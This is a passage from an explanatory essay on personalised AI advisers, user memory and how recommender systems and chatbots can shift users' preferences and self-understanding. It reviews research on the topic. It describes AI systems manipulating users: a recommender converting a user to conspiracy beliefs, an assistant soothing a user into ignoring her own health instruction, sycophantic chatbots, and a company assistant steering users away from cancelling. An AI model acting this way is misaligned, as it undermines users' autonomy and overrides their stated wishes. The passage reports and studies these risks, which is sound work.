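At first the user benefits from watching. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ videos on average, and each brings a net benefit of $\bar v - W$. Then she has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep her there for another $p/(1-p)$ videos on average, each of which costs her $W$. Her expected welfare $S$ and session length $T$ are therefore

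$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the first expression is negative, she knows a visit would leave her worse off and stays away, so both expressions become zero. Suppose $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$.

| Moreishness $p$ | Videos per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
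| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform measured only session length, its results would seem to keep improving until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero welfare. Here that happens at $p = 10/11$, just before she gives up.

More data on session length wouldn't reveal the problem. If the platform had found videos that held her real interest for longer, with $q$ at about 0.93 and no moreishness, her sessions would also average 14 videos, but her welfare would be 14 instead of 6.

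Gripping videos aren't always bad for people, since they may also be more enjoyable. If the average value in this example rose from 2 to $2 + 0.4p$, welfare would be highest at $p = 0.5$, where it would be 11. So, just as the host shouldn't ban chips, the platform can't simply remove every gripping video.

The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. It also assumes that the forward-looking self's preferences are the user's real ones. That is sensible for chips, but it assumes an answer to the question Lang's adviser has to answer. Applied to Huck, the model could treat his plan to report Jim, rather than the sympathy that stopped him, as his real preference.

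### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for a similar gap on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

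Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But participants rated the ranked tweets higher than the recent ones by only 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. This suggests that time spent is not a good guide to what people want. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political groups, by 0.24.

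So engagement has some value as evidence. Ranking tweets by it did slightly better than showing people the newest tweets, but it did worse on politics, where a tweet can get a reaction by making people angry.

Milli and colleagues then made a new list for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that the person had most wanted to see. This list was less angry and less hostile than the ranked feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Some of these people probably also wish to be open-minded, so a stated preference about a tweet, though more deliberate than a click, may not reflect the aspirational self.

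The algorithm had picked about half of a small pool of tweets, so a platform with millions to choose from might find civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Some kinds of behaviour fit people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and compared the values expressed in posts with those the users said they held. The accounts people followed fitted their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote values that the user cared less about, with a correlation of −0.15.

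The mismatch probably arises because people reply to things they object to. Likes and reposts fitted users' stated values, while replies fitted them much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against them. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. Still, an adviser should give more weight to the people someone chooses to follow than to those they argue with.

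### Co-reasoning

Lang thinks neither behaviour nor testimony is enough on its own. His remedy is co-reasoning, a continuing conversation in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons and either can challenge the other. The adviser can compare years of records, but only the user can tell it what has happened to her since and how it felt.

In co-reasoning, the adviser assumes that people keep their values unless something has changed. If the vegetarian seems to have dropped hers, she should explain why she thinks they have changed, and the adviser should explain any doubts it has. An abrupt, large and unexplained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause. The adviser might ask whether she ever objected to eating meat and how she felt when it reminded her of her diet. It might also ask whether she kept to the diet before when she found it hard, and what is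 different now. If her old ideal feels foreign to her, Lang counts that as evidence of a real change. If her answers don't settle the matter, the adviser leaves its models unchanged until it learns more.

Lang argues for this method but reports no trial of it, so we don't know how well such questions would work. They might not work well, because people making excuses are motivated to find good ones. If 70% of people whose values have changed can explain the change convincingly, and so can 60% of people who are rationalising a lapse, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds of a real change by only 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. Asking her again on Tuesday would probably help more, because she won't need an excuse for eating tonight's dinner once it is over.

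The adviser would also have to report its own reasons accurately. Lang admits that language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached the answer, though he is encouraged by new tools for inspecting their inner workings. Until those tools are reliable, the user may be defending herself against a reason that played no part in the adviser's doubt.

### Predicting and deciding

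The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) raises a more basic objection. He argues that truths about values are asystematic, meaning that they don't fit together into a consistent whole from which one could work out the missing parts. The times in a railway timetable have to be consistent, so someone who knows most of them can often infer another. But someone could know that Maya values both honesty and kindness and still be unable to infer what she should tell a friend whose new act isn't funny. Queloz concludes that people have to do more of this thinking themselves and can rely less on language models.

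In a later reply, which Lang quotes, he applied this to personalised advisers and complained that such a system "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". If the adviser tells Maya she has an 80% chance of choosing the shift, that may interest her, but it doesn't give her a reason to choose it. She still has to decide, and she could make the prediction false by choosing otherwise.

Lang replies that the objection works only against advisers that dictate what users should do or want. Co-reasoning leaves the decision with the user, and he agrees with Queloz that AI should not relieve people of that burden. This is a good answer about the final decision, but his adviser predicts whom the user wants to become before the conversation starts and bases its advice on that prediction. Where Maya hasn't yet decided what kind of person to be, there is no fact for the adviser to predict. Lang could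 accept this by leaving those parts of the aspirational self blank. The adviser would then tell her that her record doesn't settle the question, instead of offering her most probable answer.

Another option is to stop personalising moral advice. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, recounts Muriel Leuenberger's argument that we should prefer general advisers to personalised ones because moral decisions are personal. Queloz thinks both kinds have fundamental limits. A general adviser has no stored picture of the user to become outdated. But Lang points out that someone deciding about a parent's end-of-life care may get little from general remarks about autonomy and kindness. He adds that an adviser with a fixed creed would treat every change in the user's views as an error to argue away. This objection is fair against a utilitarian chatbot, but less so against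 one that explains several moral views and lets the user choose.

### Undue influence

People tend to trust machines too much, and Lang recognises that this could include trusting what machines tell them about their own values. If the adviser tells Maya that she is only tired and still loves comedy, she may believe it and book more shows, which would make the adviser seem right. He thinks the risk depends on how often someone consults the adviser, how it tries to persuade them, and how isolated or impressionable they are. By default, it should avoid emotional appeals and stick to facts, stated with as little bias as possible.

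Lang also says that advertisers, campaigns, friends and family already influence us, usually without our consent or any plan to serve our values. That's true, but an AI adviser could have a searchable record of everything we have wanted for five years, which few friends have, and could question us about why we stopped wanting something, which advertisers normally can't do.

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz takes up the political side of this problem. The company that runs an adviser has much more power than the user and could use that power to manipulate her. Co-reasoning might even help it do so. A weight-loss company's assistant, for example, might treat "I don't want to diet any more" as weakness of will and ask for a good explanation before accepting the change. The conversation could follow all of Lang's rules and still serve mainly to prevent a cancellation. Queloz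 also worries that personalised advice can treat an injustice as a personal challenge. If Maya is worn out because her ward has too few nurses, an adviser might coach her to be more patient. He would require such systems to prioritise preventing domination and to let the public contest their rules. He also thinks that some civic duties shouldn't be personalised at all.

Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, takes Queloz's criticism to be that personalisation and co-reasoning are not enough to protect users from bad actors. Queloz seems right about this. Someone has to decide which changes count as abrupt and how much explanation is enough, and a company could set those standards to suit itself even under a rule that both sides must give reasons.

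### Explaining yourself to a machine

Even an honest adviser could make unreasonable demands. Lang says that users needn't justify their new values, only their belief that their values have changed, though he concedes that in practice justifying the belief will often turn into justifying the values. Suppose an assistant has planned a woman's week around prayers for years, and she is now losing her faith. To get a different schedule, she would first have to discuss the change with the assistant, perhaps before she has told her family.

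Lang answers that the adviser never vetoes anything and only declines to revise its models. This distinction holds if the adviser only gives advice, because the user can ignore it. If the adviser also runs the user's calendar and orders their food, declining to revise its models could come close to a veto.

The demand for reasons is also hardest on some of the people Lang most wants to help. By Callard's account, someone who is just beginning to care about something can't yet explain what is good about it, so her change will look poorly supported. A fluent person with a weak excuse, meanwhile, may easily persuade the adviser. Lang thinks co-reasoning suits the beginner because aspirants need mentors and encouragement. They do, but a mentor can encourage her without first asking her to prove that she is serious.

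Much of this burden would disappear if the adviser's help didn't depend on whether a person had changed her values or lapsed. A competent person who acts against her better judgement is still making her own decision. If the vegetarian asks how to cook a steak, the adviser can mention once that she had meant to stop eating meat and then give her the recipe, unless she has asked it in advance to refuse, as in a Ulysses contract. She wouldn't have to convince the adviser that her values had changed before it helped her, but it would still need to judge whether they had in order to decide whether to raise the subject again next week.

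## What happens when the system changes the person it models?

The adviser that Lang imagines could influence the choices that later seem to prove it right. Any system that both learns from people's choices and influences them could do the same, even if it only decides which options to put on a menu.

Suppose Maya orders lunch through an app. In her first 10 orders, she chooses noodles 6 times and salad 4 times. The app then offers her only noodles, and because she is busy she takes them. After 10 more lunches, the log shows noodles 16 times in 20, or 80%. After $n$ lunches of this kind, the share is

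$$\frac{6+n}{10+n}$$

which reaches 96% when $n$ is 90. Yet Maya's taste hasn't changed, and if the app let her choose, she would still pick salad 4 times in 10.

The app should not count the extra lunches as confirmation. Like the golf photos, they are no evidence either way, because Maya would have eaten noodles whether she preferred them 60% of the time or 80%. The app can leave them out of its estimate only if it has recorded what it offered as well as what she took. Without them, the estimate would still be 60%.

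But 90 lunches of noodles might also change what Maya likes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain, as Maya's was. The log would look the same whether she had come to love noodles or had put up with them, so the app could find out only by offering her salad again.

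That takes longer than one might expect. If she picks noodles in 8 of the next 10 free choices, the odds that her preference has risen from 60% to 80% go up by a factor of only

$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.6^8 \times 0.4^2} \approx 2.5$$

If she picks them in 32 of 40, the factor is about 39, but 40 lunches take eight working weeks. Even a clear result would show only that her taste had changed, not whether it was acceptable for the app to change it.

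### Preferences that move

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process, a common mathematical model of decision-making, to include this problem. In the standard version, the system is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the user wants, and it never changes.

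Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both the world and the person, with probability

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same event can get different scores. The designer therefore has to decide whether to score events by the person's past, present or future reward function.

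In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a believer and want to see more. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his later ones. For simplicity, doing nothing scores 0. The table gives the totals if the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at each of ten steps.

| Preferences that do the scoring | Total |
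|---|---|
| The ones Bob started with | −1,000 |
| The ones he has at each step | +800 |
| The ones he ends with | +1,000 |

If the system is scored by either of the last two rows, it does better by converting Bob than by leaving him alone. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever raises the total score. With the middle row, the first showing subtracts 100 and every later one adds 100. The total over $H$ steps is therefore $100(H-2)$, so converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone whenever there are more than two steps.

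Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a single action can permanently change a person's preferences. If the best achievable long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, and the system plans far enough ahead, the best policy will make the change.

The same thing could happen with an ordinary assistant. Alice, another of the paper's invented users, has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food. The company has trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat vegetables, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

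Making the system plan less far ahead can prevent influence that takes many steps to carry out or to be rewarded, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

### Holding the system to what people wanted at first

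If only Bob's original preferences count, as in the first row of his table, the system gains nothing by changing him so that he approves of it. But if he had already believed in conspiracy theories when the system first learned what he wanted, the same rule would have it go on showing them to him and try to revive his interest if it began to fade. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot goes on encouraging those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them.

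Asking people again from time to time may not help. If the system has kept Bob a believer, he will say he likes things as they are.

A system that must follow a person's initial preferences can even change that person, as the paper shows with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would dislike the life if he became one, but at present he values being a poet and places no value on being happy. The system therefore follows his original wish, encouraging him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he scores every day of that life at −10.

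### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count.

| Rule | Preferences that do the scoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Gives the system a free hand, since only the self it has produced does the scoring |
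| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock preferences in or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would probably have had without the system | Can't aim at any improvement beyond that, and may still influence people |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often permits little except doing nothing |
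| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to choose that set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits nothing except doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward, because people click according to what they want at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots comes closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer may then score well because it flatters the raters or has faults they don't notice. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, but the second could explain why chatbots agree with users so readily.

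ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that by every set of preferences the person could reach, the policy $\pi$ must do at least as well as leaving them alone:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score under the preferences $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any $\theta$ without making it worse for another. This rule lets the system influence the person as long as all the person's possible selves would agree to it.

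The possible selves rarely all agree, and in Bob's case the only option they all accept is for the system to do nothing. Selves who may never exist also get a veto. If the system *could* turn Bob into a believer, the believer's preferences restrict what it may do for him, even if it never would do so. It is hard to see why a self that only bad treatment could produce should have a say in how the system treats the actual Bob.

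Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Designers then have to choose between systems that do only what is clearly beneficial, which may be very little, and systems that depend on somebody's judgement about which influence is acceptable. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose preferences change.

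The researchers built these tiny examples to show that each rule can fail, so we can't use them to estimate how often failures would happen. The paper's more important point, that the numbers alone can't settle whether an influence is acceptable, doesn't depend on frequency. Suppose a system gets a man to exercise after a knee operation. He hates the first session, which he scores at −100, and is glad of every later one, which he scores at +100. These are exactly Bob's scores, yet most of us would approve. The cases differ in whether the man knew what the system was doing, whether it told him the truth and whether he could have stopped it, none of which the scores record. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also can't directly record what people think about having their preferences changed, such as a person's wish for an app to get her to like running.

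Kanwal and Tran argue that people's short-term wants, practical goals, identities and values all change as they use technology, so no design is neutral. They propose that designers govern how preferences develop instead of treating them as a target to hit. In their view, the changes should be coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs and endorsed by the person on reflection, with limits on manipulation.

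A system that people use every day can't leave them unchanged. Schools and public health campaigns also set out to change what people want, and we don't usually object. But a system that governs how preferences develop needs a standard for good development, which again raises the question of who chooses it. Coherence is a worrying standard for someone who is losing her religious faith, because her values may not fit together for a year or two, and a system designed to keep them coherent could hold her back.

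### Do recommendations change what people think?

A system may have an incentive to change people without being able to. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people, that tested whether recommendations change political attitudes. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, each person watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A random half of the people got two recommendations from each side. For the rest, three of the four came from the same side as the video they had just watched.

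The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among liberals, the share of liberal videos chosen was 6 percentage points higher with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. Among conservatives, it was 12 points lower. Someone picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, simply because the videos on offer were different.

Liu and colleagues found that people's attitudes hardly changed, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or didn't, and there was no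 detectable difference in attitudes between the two groups.

The problem with Maya's lunch app also arises here, with real people. Judging by the log of what they watched, the slanted group would appear to have moved towards one side, when mostly the recommendations had changed. A system that treated what they watched as evidence of what they believed would make its next recommendations even more slanted. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training recommenders on behaviour produced by earlier recommendations can make users' behaviour more alike.

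The experiments were sensitive enough to detect some persuasion. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. But people spent only about 23 minutes on the site, which is long for an experiment but far less than years of using YouTube. The recommendations also responded only to the last video, not to a person's whole viewing history. And most Americans have already heard a lot about gun control. If weak preferences are the easiest to change, a null result about gun control is weak evidence that recommendations don't change what people want for lunch or how they feel about a hobby they took up last month.

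Some evidence suggests that people can get out of such a loop. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Hosseinmardi and others, who had automated accounts copy the viewing histories of real people and then switch to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the accounts' earlier extreme viewing. The fast forgetting that made Maya's restaurant record unstable helps here, because a person who starts choosing differently soon gets different recommendations. She still has to find something different to choose, which the lunch app made harder by removing the salads.

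### A week with a chatbot that remembers

Chatbots could have more influence than a list of videos, because they answer back and may know a lot about the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells such a chatbot. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a language model about relationship topics such as setting boundaries. One group's model had no personal information, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third's received a profile drawn from a long survey that everyone had filled in beforehand.

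People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on, and rated it more competent and more useful. Memory didn't increase any of these effects, and it didn't affect whether people regretted what they had shared or their general confidence in their ability to cope. Participants did notice the personalisation, so a failure to notice it can't explain the null results. But because everyone talked to a chatbot, we can't tell how much of the change over the week came from the chatbot and how much from answering the same questions five times.

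Memory did make a difference in a few places. The number of personal details people disclosed rose faster in the memory group. That would matter if it lasted, because the system would have more to draw on in the next conversation. But the average difference was small (3.34 details against 3.04) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a separate task, the memory group also accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions, though not more of its impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons or corrected for the number of tests they ran, so some of the differences may be flukes.

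Other results went the opposite way. After the first session, both personalised groups said they were less likely to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the difference must have come from its instructions to personalise or something else about the prompt. By the end of the week, the memory group also found it slightly less acceptable for people to seek advice from chatbots.

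Five days is short, and the researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller effects. They measured attitudes to AI and to advice but didn't ask whether participants' tastes or views of themselves had changed, which is what Carroll and Osler worry about.

The earlier studies that Akbulut and colleagues review also have mixed results. In a 2025 trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, a chatbot with access to past chats was no more appealing and had no effect on people's social or emotional health, but people were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that tailoring political arguments to a person mattered little compared with the choice of model, its training and its style of argument. But in 2024, Matz and colleagues found that messages were more persuasive than generic ones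 when ChatGPT matched them to people's personalities or politics. So information about a person may help a system to change them, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes a large difference.

### Coming to prefer the machine

Using a system may also change how much people want to use it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their answer. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

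That is a large difference for a five-minute chat, but most of it seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to do it again. They had found the stranger much less judgemental than they expected. Before the chat, 69.6% of participants in one experiment and 63.2% in the other had picked the AI, and the share after an AI chat was close to that. The comparison is rough because one question was about this experience and the other about a future one.

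Among people who had wanted a human, those given the AI were more likely to choose AI next time than those given a human, and they rated the AI's support higher than they had predicted. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

These studies didn't vary memory, so they can't show that a chatbot needs a record of someone to have this effect. The change in preference is also not clearly bad. Someone who tries something and finds it better than she expected has learned from it, which is a good reason to change a preference. But if she then stops calling her sister, her sister may think the change was for the worse, and in a year she might too. Measured by real-time reward, the change would count as a success whether or not she came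 to regret it.

### Being told who you are

A system can also change how people understand themselves. In the Hindustan Times article about Del Rosario, the philosopher Lucy Osler describes chatbots that build a story about a user from what the user tells them, then repeat it back as if it were fact. If someone says she feels insecure and anxious, the chatbot may keep reminding her after she has moved on. Osler says such reminders can "box you in" and make a story about oneself seem more real.

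Suppose Maya says once, after a bad week, that she is an anxious person. The assistant mentions her anxiety in three later conversations, and each time she lets it pass or agrees. A system that took her responses as confirmation would count four pieces of evidence that she is anxious, although only her first remark was independent of the assistant. Maya would make the same mistake if she thought the assistant had reached its opinion without relying on what she told it.

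*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) explains why people might believe what an AI system tells them about themselves. We normally work out stories about ourselves in conversation, and other people correct us. Osler's sister would agree that she is bossy but raise an eyebrow if she claimed to be quiet. A chatbot can take the sister's place by asking questions and offering interpretations. If it tells someone that she was brave to have a difficult conversation at work, she may adopt a view of herself that she wouldn't have reached alone. People also tend to think of a chatbot as impartial, since it has no feelings to hurt and has processed a vast amount of text. They may therefore trust its account of their lives over their own, which the philosopher Eleanor Byrne calls narrative deference.

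Recommender systems can do something similar without conversation. Osler imagines TikTok detecting that she has watched more pottery videos and showing her more of them, until a passing interest becomes part of who she thinks she is. She calls this "narrative railroading". Spotify goes further and tells listeners what type they are, such as "The Connoisseur". When a phone sets family Christmas photos to sentimental music, it makes the family seem loving, perhaps because nobody photographed the arguments. Someone trying to make sense of an abusive relationship could doubt her memories after seeing an album of smiling photos.

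Osler's other worry is that users may have too much control over the story. Chatbots tend to agree with people, as the tests of remembered beliefs showed, so users can get support for almost any account of themselves. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested at Windsor in 2021 after setting out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and the chatbot he thought of as his girlfriend reassured him about his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis. Osler (2025) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that in such cases delusions and distorted self-narratives can arise from the exchange between person and chatbot.

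A user can defer to a chatbot and control it at the same time. The user supplies the story, the chatbot agrees, and the user takes the agreement as a second opinion. A friend who had heard about a bad week might instead point out that the user always talks like this in March.

Osler offers arguments and examples, not measurements, so we don't know how often any of this happens to people who are well. *Tailored to you* detected no effect on people's confidence in coping, which suggests that five days of ordinary advice don't do much damage. But confidence in coping is only a small part of how people see themselves.

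Osler grants that records can also help people understand themselves. Women have used apps to track symptoms over months, and the results have helped them and their doctors recognise endometriosis, a painful condition that doctors often miss. The women learned things from these records that they couldn't have learned from memory, and had evidence to show a sceptical doctor. Osler also discusses Anna Bortolan's suggestion that stored memories can support people during depression, when their self-image is likely to be distorted. A mood tracker might show someone that her low periods usually pass within a few weeks, at a time when she can't believe it.

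Del Rosario's chatbot kept bringing up his divorce, but even he valued that it had the full context of his life. "It feels good to be seen, even if it is by an AI chatbot," he said. He was also dealing with the death of his mother two years earlier, his children and his job, and the chatbot was sometimes the only one he had told about all of it.

A record that helps someone through depression may hinder them after they recover. Osler imagines a person who kept digital diaries, artwork and mood logs during many years of depression. He may struggle to think of himself as happy because so much of what he can look up records his depression. The files are accurate, so correcting errors wouldn't help. He needs to see the old material less often, but he may not want to lose it.

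## How could personalisation follow context and leave room for change?

Maya may want an assistant to keep much of what it remembers about her, such as her comedy and her old taste for steak, without bringing it up all the time, as with the recovered man's files on his depression. Designers have tried to limit which parts of someone's life a memory can affect and how long it shapes answers.

### Walls between parts of a life

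The simplest approach is to let people describe themselves. Most assistants accept standing instructions that apply to every chat. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, compared five assistants and found that ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters on its free plan and 5,000 on paid ones. Maya could use this space for several profiles: brief and formal for hospital emails, silly for comedy, and practical for the family. These would tell the assistant what she wants in each role, which was enough for models in Li and colleagues' test to behave correctly almost every time. But the assistant would still have to work out which profile a message calls for, and Maya would have to remember to rewrite the text when she changed.

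Projects let Maya choose which profile applies by choosing where she starts a chat. In ChatGPT, a user can give a project its own memory, so that its chats can draw on one another but not on conversations outside it. OpenAI recommends this for keeping one area of work separate. The software developer Simon Willison, in *ChatGPT release notes*, quotes the company's announcement that nothing from such a project carries over into later chats elsewhere. This should work better than asking a model to ignore what it has read, because the memories never reach the prompt, but it depends on Maya starting every chat in the right place.

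Keeping projects separate can also block memories that a user needs in more than one of them. Suppose she discusses her epilepsy in a health project and plans a holiday in a travel project. The assistant recommends a cheap overnight flight, although a lack of sleep can bring on her seizures. In *Allow Project Isolation Without Disabling Saved Memory*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Mina_Blue asks for projects that ignore one another but can all read the user's saved memories. That would let the assistant see her epilepsy when it plans the trip, along with everything else she has saved. It would be safer to share only a short list of facts across all projects, chosen because forgetting them could do serious harm.

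A gentler method keeps all the memories in the prompt and sorts them under headings. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested this with seven models on PersistBench, the benchmark for cross-domain leakage. A language model put each memory under one of eleven headings, such as health, employment and romantic. In the most successful version, the language model could also create up to two headings of its own.

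The paper reports that this version reduced leakage by 8.8% on average, which must mean percentage points. Average leakage therefore fell from 56.2% to about 47.4%, or roughly 16% fewer failures. The 8.8% can't be a relative fall because leakage fell in all seven models, and in four of them it fell by 17% to 20% of its starting value (for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 69% to 55%), so the average relative fall must be higher than 8.8%.

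| What the model received | Leakage | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Headings the model could add to | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Plain list and an instruction to ignore memories unless clearly needed | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| The same instruction and headings the model could add to | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Only memories similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

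Sorting the memories of 500 invented users under headings cost only $0.35 to $6.11, depending on the model. The best version of the headings also made models slightly better at using helpful memories, but a plain instruction reduced leakage far more than headings did. Filtering memories by similarity prevented only slightly more leakage than combining the instruction with headings, and it was much worse at keeping useful memories. None of the headings did much to stop models agreeing with remembered beliefs, and the failure rate there stayed at around 95%.

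One example shows how sorting a user's memories under headings can help. A marketing strategist asked for a plan to launch a high-speed delivery service, and the user's stored memories included the death of a sister in a collision with a lorry. When GPT-OSS-120B was given the memories as a plain list, it wrote a section on safety that mentioned the user's "personal connection to road safety". When the death was listed under "social" and the job under "employment", the model left the sister out.

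Sorting memories under headings fails when a memory doesn't clearly belong to one of them. In one case, a friend's stroke ended up under the user's own health. Most memories went under "personal", which is too broad to separate them much. The samples had at most 16 memories each, while a real account can have hundreds.

### Who else will read it?

Headings sort memories by subject, but whether a fact belongs in a message also depends on who will receive it. Sibo Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes attaching to each memory the list of people who were present when the assistant learned it. Call that list $\mathrm{Aud}(m)$, the audience of memory $m$, and let $V$ be the people in the present conversation. The memory may enter the prompt only if

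$$V \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(m)$$

which means that everyone now present was in the original audience.

Suppose Maya's assistant takes part in her group chats, and she tells two colleagues, Ana and Ben, that she is moving to another ward. The assistant can use this later when she talks to Ben alone. If Ana tells Maya about her own pregnancy in a private chat, the assistant can't use that in any conversation with Ben. When it can't tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

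Summaries could undermine this rule by mixing facts from different conversations. Liu's *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) therefore restricts a combined summary to people who are in the audience of every source. A summary of the group chat and Ana's message would be open to Maya and Ana but not to Ben. Maya can widen an audience only by releasing a specific memory to specific people.

Liu tested two versions of the system on 10,000 computer-generated histories. None of the 200,000 prompts these versions assembled contained a forbidden memory, compared with 82% of the prompts from a system that selected memories only by relevance. The rule excludes forbidden memories by design, so the test shows that the software applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule matches what people want.

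The results for useful memories are more informative. Liu measured what share of the permitted evidence needed for an answer appeared among the first five memories retrieved. The share was 97.2% with the audience rule, 67.4% when the system considered only relevance, and 74.0% when it kept each conversation completely separate. Forbidden memories had been taking places that useful ones could have filled. The histories deliberately contained many similar facts about other people, so the gain could be smaller in ordinary use.

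The rule depends on the system knowing who is present. It is also stricter than most people would be. If Maya tells Ana and Ben separately that she is moving house, the assistant can't mention it when both are there. A bigger limitation is that the rule does not prevent distortion. When Maya is alone with the assistant, $V$ contains only her, so the rule allows every memory. Del Rosario was also alone with his chatbot, so under this rule it could have kept blaming his divorce for everything.

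Emails need an extra step, because the recipients aren't in the conversation when the assistant writes the draft. To keep Maya's epilepsy private, the system would have to treat the recipients as if they were present. It would then leave out everything she had told it privately until she agreed to share it. Requiring her permission seems right for a diagnosis but tedious for something like the time her shift ends.

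### Training a model to hold back

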